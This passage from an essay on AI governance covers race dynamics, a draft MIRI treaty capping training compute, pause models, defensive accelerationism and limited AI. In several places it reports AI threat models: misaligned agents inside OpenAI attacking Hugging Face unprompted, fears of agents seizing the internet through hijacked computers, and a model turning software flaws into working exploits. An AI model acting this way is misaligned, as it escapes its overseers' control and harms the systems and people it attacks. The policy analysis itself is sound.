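| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A therefore builds whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each country would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

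Now suppose that both governments come to fear that superintelligence would also destroy the country that built it, so that building alone is worth only 2. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (3 rather than 2). If B builds, A still does better by building (1 rather than 0). Mutual restraint is stable once the countries trust each other, but a race is also stable if they don't. If A thinks there is a probability *q* that B will hold back, holding back is worth 3*q* to A and building is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A does better by holding back if *q* is more than one half.

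The game changes once building alone is worth less than 3. Suppose a safe success is worth the original 4, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the other numbers stay the same. Building alone is then worth less than 3 to a government that puts the chance of catastrophe above 25 per cent. If the government values a catastrophe at −10, a chance of just over 7 per cent is enough. Two governments could both accept the 10 per cent figure from the surveys of AI researchers and still be playing different games, because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

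If only A's leaders become afraid, B still builds whatever A does, and A then builds too because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Both governments will hold back only if each is afraid and believes the other is too.

The choice is simpler if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, everyone dies whenever anyone builds powerful AI. Every outcome except mutual restraint is then equally bad for both countries, so a government can never gain by building. A government that fully accepted this argument would hold back even if it didn't trust its rival. Trust matters to governments that think the danger is serious but also think they might build powerful AI without disaster.

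### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Talk of a race can decide the outcome in the second version of the example, but not in the first, where both countries build anyway. If a minister announces that the other side will never stop, she lowers her own government's estimate of *q*. The other side hears her and concludes that her country is about to build, so its estimate falls too. Both can then start building, and each will see the other's project as proof that it was right.

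Something like this happened with nuclear missiles. During the 1960 American presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In fact the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. The United States built about a thousand long-range missiles over the next few years, and the Soviet Union later built even more. Both countries had other reasons to arm, but the false belief in a gap made restraint politically harder.

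Companies can reason the same way. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. If every participant thinks this, each can be right that dropping out alone would change little, even though the race exists only because they all take part.

Still, nobody can end a race by refusing to mention it. A government that wrongly believes its rival has stopped gets the worst outcome in the table. If a rival is building, officials need to know, and a ban on alarming language would leave them less prepared. They can instead say how strong the evidence is and what would persuade them to stop. Rather than calling the race inevitable, a government could say it would stop if it could inspect its rival's data centres, which would give the rival a reason to allow inspections.

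### The Statement on Superintelligence

For all countries to choose not to build powerful AI, many people would have to share the fear of catastrophe. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports going ahead. It later had 134,015 signatures, judging by a figure beside it on the institute's website.

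Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, among the signatories of an open letter on superintelligence. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. People this far apart in politics seldom sign the same letter, but the signatories do not all agree on what it asks for. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed it, says it is not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners wanted in 2023.

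The difference matters because the statement does not define either condition. Researchers disagree so widely about the risk that a broad consensus may be decades away. Scientists would also have to agree that a technology was safe before anyone was allowed to build it. Engineers can approve a bridge before anyone drives over it, and scientists could do the same for AI if they had a well-tested theory that predicted how weaker systems behave, but nobody has one. A prohibition with these conditions is temporary in principle but could last for a very long time.

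The evidence of public support is also weaker than the campaign claims. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because some of the 95 per cent may want a regulated race or have no opinion. The poll still shows a clear majority for something close to the statement's first condition.

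### What a ban would forbid

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence worldwide. In their book, they propose that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more powerful AI methods should be illegal. If a country ignores every warning, they think other countries should destroy its illegal data centres, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2023.

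Scher and colleagues at MIRI turned this kind of ban into a draft treaty with fifteen articles. Like an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), it borrows from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The new treaty would forbid countries to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows in advance which system would cross that line, it would also limit the computing power used in a training run, measured by the number of arithmetic operations.

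| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only approved methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is below what some companies have already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

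Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. With that many chips, someone could reach the lower training limit in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one. A hidden group of chips just below the threshold would therefore be little use for building a large model.

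The draft treaty would restrict research as well as hardware, because better methods produce more capable AI with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in just over four years an unmonitored training run of 10²² operations could produce an AI system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today. The restrictions would cover research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. Companies could still develop AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

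To check all this, inspectors would count chips and track new ones from factory to data centre. They could measure a data centre's power use, or rerun some of its declared work to see whether the results matched. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so inspectors could also require slow cables that make training impractical. A country would have to protect whistleblowers and, if the treaty's council approved an inspection, give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours.

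### Who enforces it, and who can leave

The United States and China would initially be the council's only members. Countries would first use measures such as sanctions against anyone who broke the rules. As a last resort, they could sabotage or seize chips, or bomb the facilities. A country that took such action would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. These rules would apply even to countries that had not signed.

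The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and there was an established consensus that their methods worked on superintelligence. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to give up or destroy its monitored chips and chip-making equipment, and the remaining members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

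Most of the treaty's enforcement is aimed at weaker countries. The council can order a surprise inspection only if all its members agree, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities. Each would run its own intelligence effort, which would reduce the problem but couldn't get inspectors inside. A promise not to retaliate after an air strike would also be hard to rely on if the target had nuclear weapons. The treaty might stop a small country from building superintelligence against the wishes of both powers, but it would stop the United States and China only as long as each preferred the agreement to a race.

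Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They outline a gradual route that starts with sharing information and warning each other about large training runs. They also argue against waiting until the danger is obvious, because once a company has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control every copy of it as well as all new training. That would take much more invasive measures.

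### Whether enforcement would create the dystopia

Suleyman predicts that control strict enough to prevent a catastrophe would become oppressive. But the draft treaty would be much less intrusive than the mass surveillance Bostrom imagines for a vulnerable world, in which everyone would wear a camera. Under the treaty, inspectors would watch data centres and chip factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Even watching all 70,000 would mean watching about one person in 100,000 worldwide.

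But those people would lose important freedoms. Governments would track where some of them worked and interview them about their research. American and Chinese auditors might sit inside their organisations. A scientist could be punished, perhaps severely, for publishing or teaching a forbidden idea. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A government that wanted to silence a critic could claim that her work was restricted research, and outsiders would find this hard to check if the evidence was secret.

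Scher and colleagues reply that the world is already heading for a greater danger of tyranny. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Their treaty would give governments time to decide how to prevent that. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries could limit abuse.

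This reply works against someone who would let the companies go ahead. It is less relevant if developers are not on course to make superintelligence obey anyone, as Scher and colleagues believe. In that case, their main reason for accepting some risk of oppression is the risk of extinction, and readers who think extinction very unlikely will accept much less risk of oppression. The reply also compares the treaty only with an unregulated race. A country could instead license large training runs and leave research free. This would threaten liberty less than the treaty or the race, although Scher and colleagues don't think it would prevent superintelligence.

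The restrictions may also have to tighten, because chip controls weaken as training methods improve. Even if the research ban slowed this improvement, so that the computing power needed for a given ability fell by a third each year instead of two thirds, an unmonitored training run could match today's forbidden ones after about 11 years. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt may have to last for decades. They call monitoring ordinary computers morally undesirable and are not sure it is possible. Avoiding a dystopia in the long run therefore depends on how well governments can enforce the most illiberal part of the treaty, the suppression of new ideas.

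### How long a mutual pause could last

Both countries in a pause would be tempted to cheat. In the first version of the two-country example, a country that builds secretly while the other holds back gets 4. Suppose that if the other country finds out in time, it starts building too, and both get 1. If the probability of being caught in time is *d*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, on average. This is less than the 3 from cooperating if *d* is more than one third. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch most cheating to make it worse than cooperating. But if *d* were only just above one third, a country that cheated anyway would succeed nearly two times out of three.

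Gan's model has similar payoffs and adds the cost of monitoring. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. During the pause, both countries stop training more capable AI but keep installing chips. A secret project that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up with the leader sooner. Inspectors then have to find it faster, which costs more.

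| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 just before month 19, although the follower appears no closer to the leader than at the start. From then on, each country would rather race than pay for the inspections. The agreement could last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much. If the leader needed two months to restart its own programme after discovering a cheat, the agreement would last only 11 months. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than any of these periods.

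Rivals with equal computing power have even less time. The follower would need only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap. The two could never agree on a pause at the original monitoring cost, but they could start one if that cost were halved.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs as illustrations, so month 19 is not a forecast. The model also ignores the risk that inspectors may learn military secrets, which governments care about a lot. The general result, that time to respond runs out while the visible gap stays the same, is more reliable, but it depends on chips continuing to pile up. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year and would stop research on faster ones. Both measures would make the time to respond run out more slowly, but they would be expensive for chip makers and their customers. Gan himself suggests that both countries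 commit to the same amount of safety research. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, and in his example it extends the agreement to about 25 months.

Fear of a race can also weaken the agreement, because the threat to start racing deters cheating only if the other country would carry it out. When Gan replaces his mild assumptions about danger with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race becomes so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting, even after it finds a secret project. The follower can then cheat without being punished. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable, but by month 10 monitoring is too expensive. Scher and colleagues' punishments, such as imposing sanctions or destroying a data centre, avoid this problem because a country can carry them out without building anything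 dangerous itself, but they create a greater risk of war.

### What earlier restraint required

People have held back from dangerous technologies before. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. Scientists largely complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with guidelines. Most experiments could resume with precautions, but the riskiest, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, remained off limits.

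The moratorium lasted about seven months. It was possible because few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on the same public funders, who could later insist on the guidelines. Nobody was making much money from the work yet. In the following years the feared accidents did not happen, and regulators relaxed the rules. But scientists' good intentions did not bind every government. In the same decade the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspections, and the country secretly set up a huge biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

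The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and, according to Scher and colleagues, has 191 parties. Inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Countries that agreed not to have nuclear weapons got access to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and some also relied on an ally's nuclear protection. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and tested a bomb in 2006.

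These failures have been tolerable because a few more nuclear powers have not so far led to nuclear war. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even one failure of a ban on superintelligence would be intolerable. The treaty also let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, so the most powerful states gave up very little. Under a ban on superintelligence, the two leading countries would have to stop first. But they would be forgoing a weapon that nobody has yet, which governments usually find easier than giving up one they own.

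The restraint on mirror life is the closest of the three to abstention. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned of this in the journal *Science*. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

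No laboratory is known to have made a mirror cell since then, but this is not much of a test, because the scientists thought making one would take at least another ten years. Researchers also gave up little, since they can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without making a living cell, and no company or army depended on making one first. AI developers already have products, customers and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The mirror-life scientists spoke up before anyone had such interests in mirror cells, but a ban on superintelligence would have to overcome them.

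## Building protective or limited technologies first

People can choose which technologies to develop first and which to put off, instead of building everything or stopping altogether. Suleyman's list of openness, control and abstention leaves out this option. Some writers want defenses developed before the weapons they protect against. Others want AI that is extremely capable at certain jobs instead of a superintelligence that could do nearly everything.

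### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002 Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from others. He called this differential technological development. He doubted that any ban on a profitable technology could be fully enforced while the world had many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough despite some violations, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned object were a tiny machine that copied itself and destroyed the biosphere. Governments and funders can still influence how fast each technology develops, and sometimes which comes first. In biology, his approach means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

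Suppose a cheap way to make a deadly virus will appear in ten years and a good defence in fifteen. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent in each unprotected year, the total risk over the five-year gap is 4.9 per cent. Developing the defence three years sooner or delaying the virus by three years would cut this to 2 per cent. Delaying both by three years would leave the risk unchanged, because the gap would still be five years.

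Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford developed the idea in *Differential technology development* (2022). They suggest advancing three kinds of technology. Defensive technologies limit the harm from an attack, as a vaccine does. Safety technologies, such as software that stops a DNA synthesiser from making known pathogens, make a dangerous technology less dangerous. Substitutes do the same job as a riskier technology, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

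The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can influence when it arrives. The team's later journal article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), concludes that both are "sometimes viable". Clean energy is a favourable example, because scientists understood the harm from carbon dioxide decades ago and subsidies helped to make solar panels cheap. AI is harder to classify as protective or dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting because it could help people deal with other dangers. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the greatest danger could accept his principle but conclude that superintelligence should be developed last.

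### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, broadened this principle into a programme. He was responding partly to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up technological progress in general. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he shares much of its enthusiasm and writes that even a decade of delay does enormous harm. He makes an exception for AI because it could overtake humans and become the dominant species. He proposes defensive accelerationism (d/acc) instead, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority.

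His update, *d/acc* (2025), covers four fields:

- **Biological defence:** air filters, tests for viruses in wastewater, and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from public instructions.
- **Cyber-defence:** cryptography, secure hardware, and mathematical proofs that a program does what it should.
- **Information defence:** tools that help people judge what is true, such as the Community Notes that users attach to misleading posts on X.
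- **Physical defence:** equipment that keeps people safe and supplied, such as solar panels and batteries that work when the grid fails.

Buterin illustrates the biological part with a story set in 2042. A virus that might once have been five times worse than Covid-19 dies out within two months, because most buildings filter their air and 60 per cent of people wear a mask or stay at home when a pocket tester detects it. Weak measures can achieve this because their effects multiply. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, filters that halve transmission reduce that number to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then take precautions that prevent 60 per cent of the infections they would cause, the number falls to 0.96, which is below one, so the outbreak shrinks.

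Building protective technologies first appeals to Buterin largely because it doesn't require surveillance. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, as in Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he argues, people suffer repeated disasters until someone offers to protect them and stays in power permanently. He adds that central authorities make mistakes that affect everyone at once, citing the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid-19 is airborne. His programme therefore addresses both the catastrophe that could follow from open development and the surveillance that governments might impose to prevent it.

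Buterin also asked his Twitter followers whether they would prefer advanced AI to be monopolised by one group with a ten-year lead or delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, whichever company, government or international body would have held the monopoly. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so their distrust of monopolies is unsurprising.

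Nielsen likes the programme but thinks it lacks a way to make safety profitable. Clean air in a public building protects everyone who enters, whether or not they paid for it, so companies have too little reason to provide it. He estimates that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin has since designed a funding scheme in which human jurors compare a small sample of projects and competing AI models fill in the other comparisons. This could help divide money sensibly, but someone still has to provide it.

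His optimism about defence also depends on having time to react. He writes that newer technology often fixes the problems older technology caused, as happened with smog and the ozone layer. But people lived with smog for generations before they cleaned it up, and if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to build a fix. Some weapons may also have no workable defence. Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for devastating technologies that are trivial to make once someone knows how, like the easy nuclear bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment. If they exist, he thinks the only sensible policy is to avoid discovering them, and d/acc includes no method for doing that.

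### An emergency brake on computing

Critics in AI safety told Buterin that his defences might arrive too late. Building them could take decades, but the critics expected human-level AI within three years and superintelligence three years after that. He called this the most compelling argument against his first essay, and *d/acc* proposes two ways to slow dangerous AI.

One is legal liability for people who use, supply or develop AI that does harm. He would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, so a laboratory with badly secured machines would have to pay if an AI used them in an attack. This would encourage everyone to improve their security, but it might bankrupt a small laboratory that was itself a victim. Liability cannot deter armed forces that are above the law, and no one could enforce it after human extinction.

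If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. A component in large AI chips would let them run only if they received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers could not exempt a particular company or army. Consumer laptops would be unaffected.

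The computing power used to train AI doubles every six months, by Gan's figure, so a 90 per cent cut would return developers to roughly the level of 20 months earlier, and a 99 per cent cut to the level of 40 months earlier. Buterin regards such a cut as a stopgap, because he expects anything that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years, so people would have to use the pause to build defences.

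The all-or-nothing design would also make the brake hard to use. The signers would have to shut down AI in hospitals and banks along with the dangerous project, so they might hesitate until it was too late. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI disaster, yet they would have to buy chips that foreigners could switch off. If three bodies had to sign, any one of them could threaten to stop most of the world's AI.

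Buterin still prefers building the ability to pause AI over pausing it immediately. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI* reports that in December 2025 he responded to Sanders' call for a moratorium on data centres by recommending a "pause button" instead. A government could build one without agreeing on how dangerous AI is today, but it would need to decide in advance what would justify using it.

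### Whether defence can be separated from attack

Nielsen doubts that people can sort technologies neatly into defensive and offensive ones, because most have both uses. Many nuclear-armed countries describe their weapons as defensive. The distinction is clearest when a defence works without anyone knowing the details of the attack. An air filter removes an unfamiliar virus as well as a familiar one, and nobody can use it to start a pandemic. The distinction is much less clear in software security, where defenders have to look for the same flaws as attackers.

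Cybersecurity became a practical test of the idea in 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but gave access to dozens of companies and open-source groups that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. OpenAI also gave approved security workers access to abilities that it blocked for ordinary users.

The defenders found many flaws to fix. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that one release in April fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. An earlier Anthropic model had found 22. Evidence from outside the AI companies also suggests that machines can both find and fix flaws. In the final of a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

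But Mythos was also much better at attack. Anthropic tested whether it could turn Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed into working attacks. Mythos succeeded 181 times, while the company's previous leading model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos also found flaws much faster than people could fix them. When Anthropic announced the programme in April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found, partly because people had to check each report before acting on it.

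A head start therefore helps only if defenders can finish most of the work before it ends. If a program has 20 serious flaws and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of fixing each one in time, there is still a 64 per cent chance that at least one remains, which may be all an attacker needs. The head start also ends when a less careful developer catches up, and Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind.

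Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can test a program before they release it, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. If developers check all new code this way, the number of flaws left to find could eventually fall. But old routers and hospital scanners that nobody updates will stay vulnerable, and the results so far count flaws and repairs, not whether criminals break into fewer systems.

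Giving defenders early access changes the order in which people gain a capability. This reduces the risk of misuse but does little to prevent loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already inside OpenAI, so restricting which customers could use a model would not have stopped them. Early access also fits badly with Buterin's wish to spread power, because the company that owns the most capable model chooses who counts as a defender. A small hospital may receive the repairs, but it has no say in which software gets repaired first.

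### AI with built-in limits

Another way to avoid the choice is to build a safer substitute for superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced that his team at Microsoft would develop AI with limited autonomy for particular problems. He wants systems that stay under human control and serve human interests. In a Project Syndicate article, *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, he aims to avoid "an unbounded entity with total autonomy" at all costs. Although he calls his goal "humanist superintelligence", AI that excelled in only one field would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense.

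Suleyman gives three examples: medical AI, AI that helps to produce cheap clean energy, and an AI companion for everyone. The companion hardly fits his description, because a system that teaches any school subject, helps with creative work and takes over everyday tasks is general by design. His medical example has a similar problem. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, coordinates general-purpose language models that can also write software or discuss philosophy. Developers can limit what a product does more easily than what its underlying model can do.

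Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, is more precise about which AI to avoid. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023, revised 2025) argues that humanity should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AI that lacks one of the three can still be very useful. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable at one task and has no autonomy. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. A chatbot can answer questions on any subject, but a person decides what it does next. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he recommends building many such forms of AI as tools for people, along with the institutions to manage them.

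This boundary is hard to enforce because each property is a matter of degree and developers can add autonomy to a finished model. Aguirre described leading systems as highly intelligent and general but limited in autonomy. That description has offered little reassurance since the Hugging Face attack, which no person directed.

Companies also have a strong reason to remove the limits. If a task takes 200 steps and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checking takes 100 minutes. An AI that needs a second per step and no approval finishes in under four minutes. A company that insists on the checks will lose customers to one that doesn't, unless a rule binds both. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe systems may be able to develop faster and operate more freely. He calls this a collective action problem and says solving it will take coordination among companies, governments and others.

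Limited AI is mainly a way to reduce what people would lose by not building powerful AI. It could bring better medicine and cheaper energy without the one-time risk of launching a superintelligence. It is a poor safeguard against misuse, since a narrow AI that is very good at designing proteins could help somebody make a biological weapon. Somebody must also still stop other developers from combining the three properties, which would require inspections and research limits like those in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

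### What limited AI could do for medicine

Medicine is the most important test of the claim that limited AI could provide most of the benefits, because much of the case for superintelligence rests on the hope that it would lengthen lives. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most and ordered more expensive tests. These are Microsoft's own figures, and the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. Better diagnosis also doesn't help a patient whose disease has no treatment.

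Drug discovery is closer to what Bostrom expects from superintelligence. Researchers have access to more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program. AlphaFold is intelligent in Aguirre's sense but neither general nor autonomous. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists look for a molecule that binds to it, but the molecule may still be poisonous or fail to treat the disease.

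A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues examined how molecules discovered with AI had fared in human trials. Of the 24 that had finished the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of the ten that had finished the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work, only four had succeeded, roughly the rate drug companies achieve without AI. With so few molecules, either rate could change a lot as more results arrive.

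Suppose AI raises the share of drug candidates that pass the first phase of clinical trials from 50 to 85 per cent, while 40 per cent still pass the second phase and 60 per cent the third. The share that pass all three then rises from 12 to 20 per cent. A company would need to start trials of about five drugs to get one success, instead of about eight, which is a large saving but would not come close to ending disease.

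One of the most encouraging results is for rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial could easily give a different result.

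A superintelligence might choose better drug targets, the step where AI has so far helped least. It would still have to test drugs in people and wait for the results, unless it could predict the effects so reliably that regulators no longer required trials. So limited AI may capture much of the benefit available within the next decade, when trials are the main delay. It is less likely to match a superintelligence over a century, especially if reversing ageing requires ideas that human scientists would not have.

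In Jones's model, even a partial reduction in the death rate from limited AI would weaken the case for taking a large risk on a more powerful system. When *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 2, an AI that raised growth to 10 per cent and halved the death rate would justify an extinction risk of up to 29 per cent. If limited AI had already halved the death rate, the riskier system would offer only faster growth, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 4 per cent. If limited AI had cut the death rate by a quarter, the acceptable risk would be about 18 per cent. A partial reduction would make much less difference to someone who, like Bostrom, expects a successful launch to give people another 1,400 years of life and does not discount the future.

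### Suleyman's ten steps

Limits and protective technologies both need somebody to pay for them and enforce them. The Coming Wave ends with ten steps meant to provide this and to keep open the narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia. In Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs go through them:

1. Fund much more work on making AI and biology safe, on the scale of the Apollo programme.
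2. Audit safety measures to check that they work.
3. Buy time by slowing development, for example with export controls.
4. Get critics to help build the technology.
5. Make companies pursue a social purpose as well as profit.
6. Have governments build technology themselves and set standards for it.
7. Agree international limits, as countries did with nuclear weapons.
8. Create a culture among researchers that takes containment seriously.
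9. Build public movements that demand it.
10. Make all these measures support one another.

The steps are more useful as a list of what containment requires than as a plan for achieving it. The first six could begin in one country. Suleyman cites his founding of DeepMind as an example of combining ethics with profit, but a company with good principles can still face rivals that ignore them. The seventh step requires the agreement that competing governments find hardest to reach, and the tenth assumes that someone can coordinate companies, states and campaigners who want different things.

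Mitcham and Fuchs call many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They borrow a contrast from the economist Richard Nelson between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. Engineers could agree on what a successful moon landing was, and the moon could not act to stop them. But people disagree about what safe AI would look like, and some gain from keeping it unsafe. Mitcham and Fuchs also ask whether any nation or international body could detect and stop dangerous AI projects around the world. They accept that European and American attempts at regulation put some of the proposed steps into practice, but doubt that either Europe or the United States could make rules for everyone.

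Suleyman partly anticipates this. He admits that there is no functioning "we" behind statements about what we should do with technology, and he proposes building one. His critics are right that he does not explain how. But some of the steps are worth taking even if no such body exists. A government that funds safety research can publish the results for all developers to use. One that audits its own companies makes their systems less likely to cause a disaster, though it could not audit a developer in a country that refused to cooperate.

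## What companies and governments have done

Nobody coordinates the companies and governments that Suleyman's ten steps depend on, but several of them changed course in 2026. One of the clearest changes came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a dilemma of his own. If careful companies don't build AI, people lose its benefits or authoritarian powers get it first, but if companies build it too fast, they are reckless.

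Amodei's version of the dilemma differs from Suleyman's. Amodei's main worry about not building AI is that somebody worse will build it, and he says little about stagnation. He also thinks the danger of building it depends on how fast and how carefully companies do so. Building more slowly is therefore a way out, as long as rivals don't use the time to overtake.

### How Amodei's position changed

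Amodei had seen less room for slowing down in January, when he published "The Adolescence of Technology". In it he warned of AI systems escaping control, terrorists and dictators using them, and mass unemployment. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings.

Amodei thought it untenable to stop the technology or even to slow it substantially. He argued that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He thought democracies could slow down slightly at most, by denying their rivals advanced chips and using part of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

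By June, Amodei wanted binding law. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares leading AI models to aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, outside experts would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He added that AI might one day be more like nuclear material than aircraft and need stricter rules, but that lawmakers should not impose them before the evidence supports them.

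In September he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

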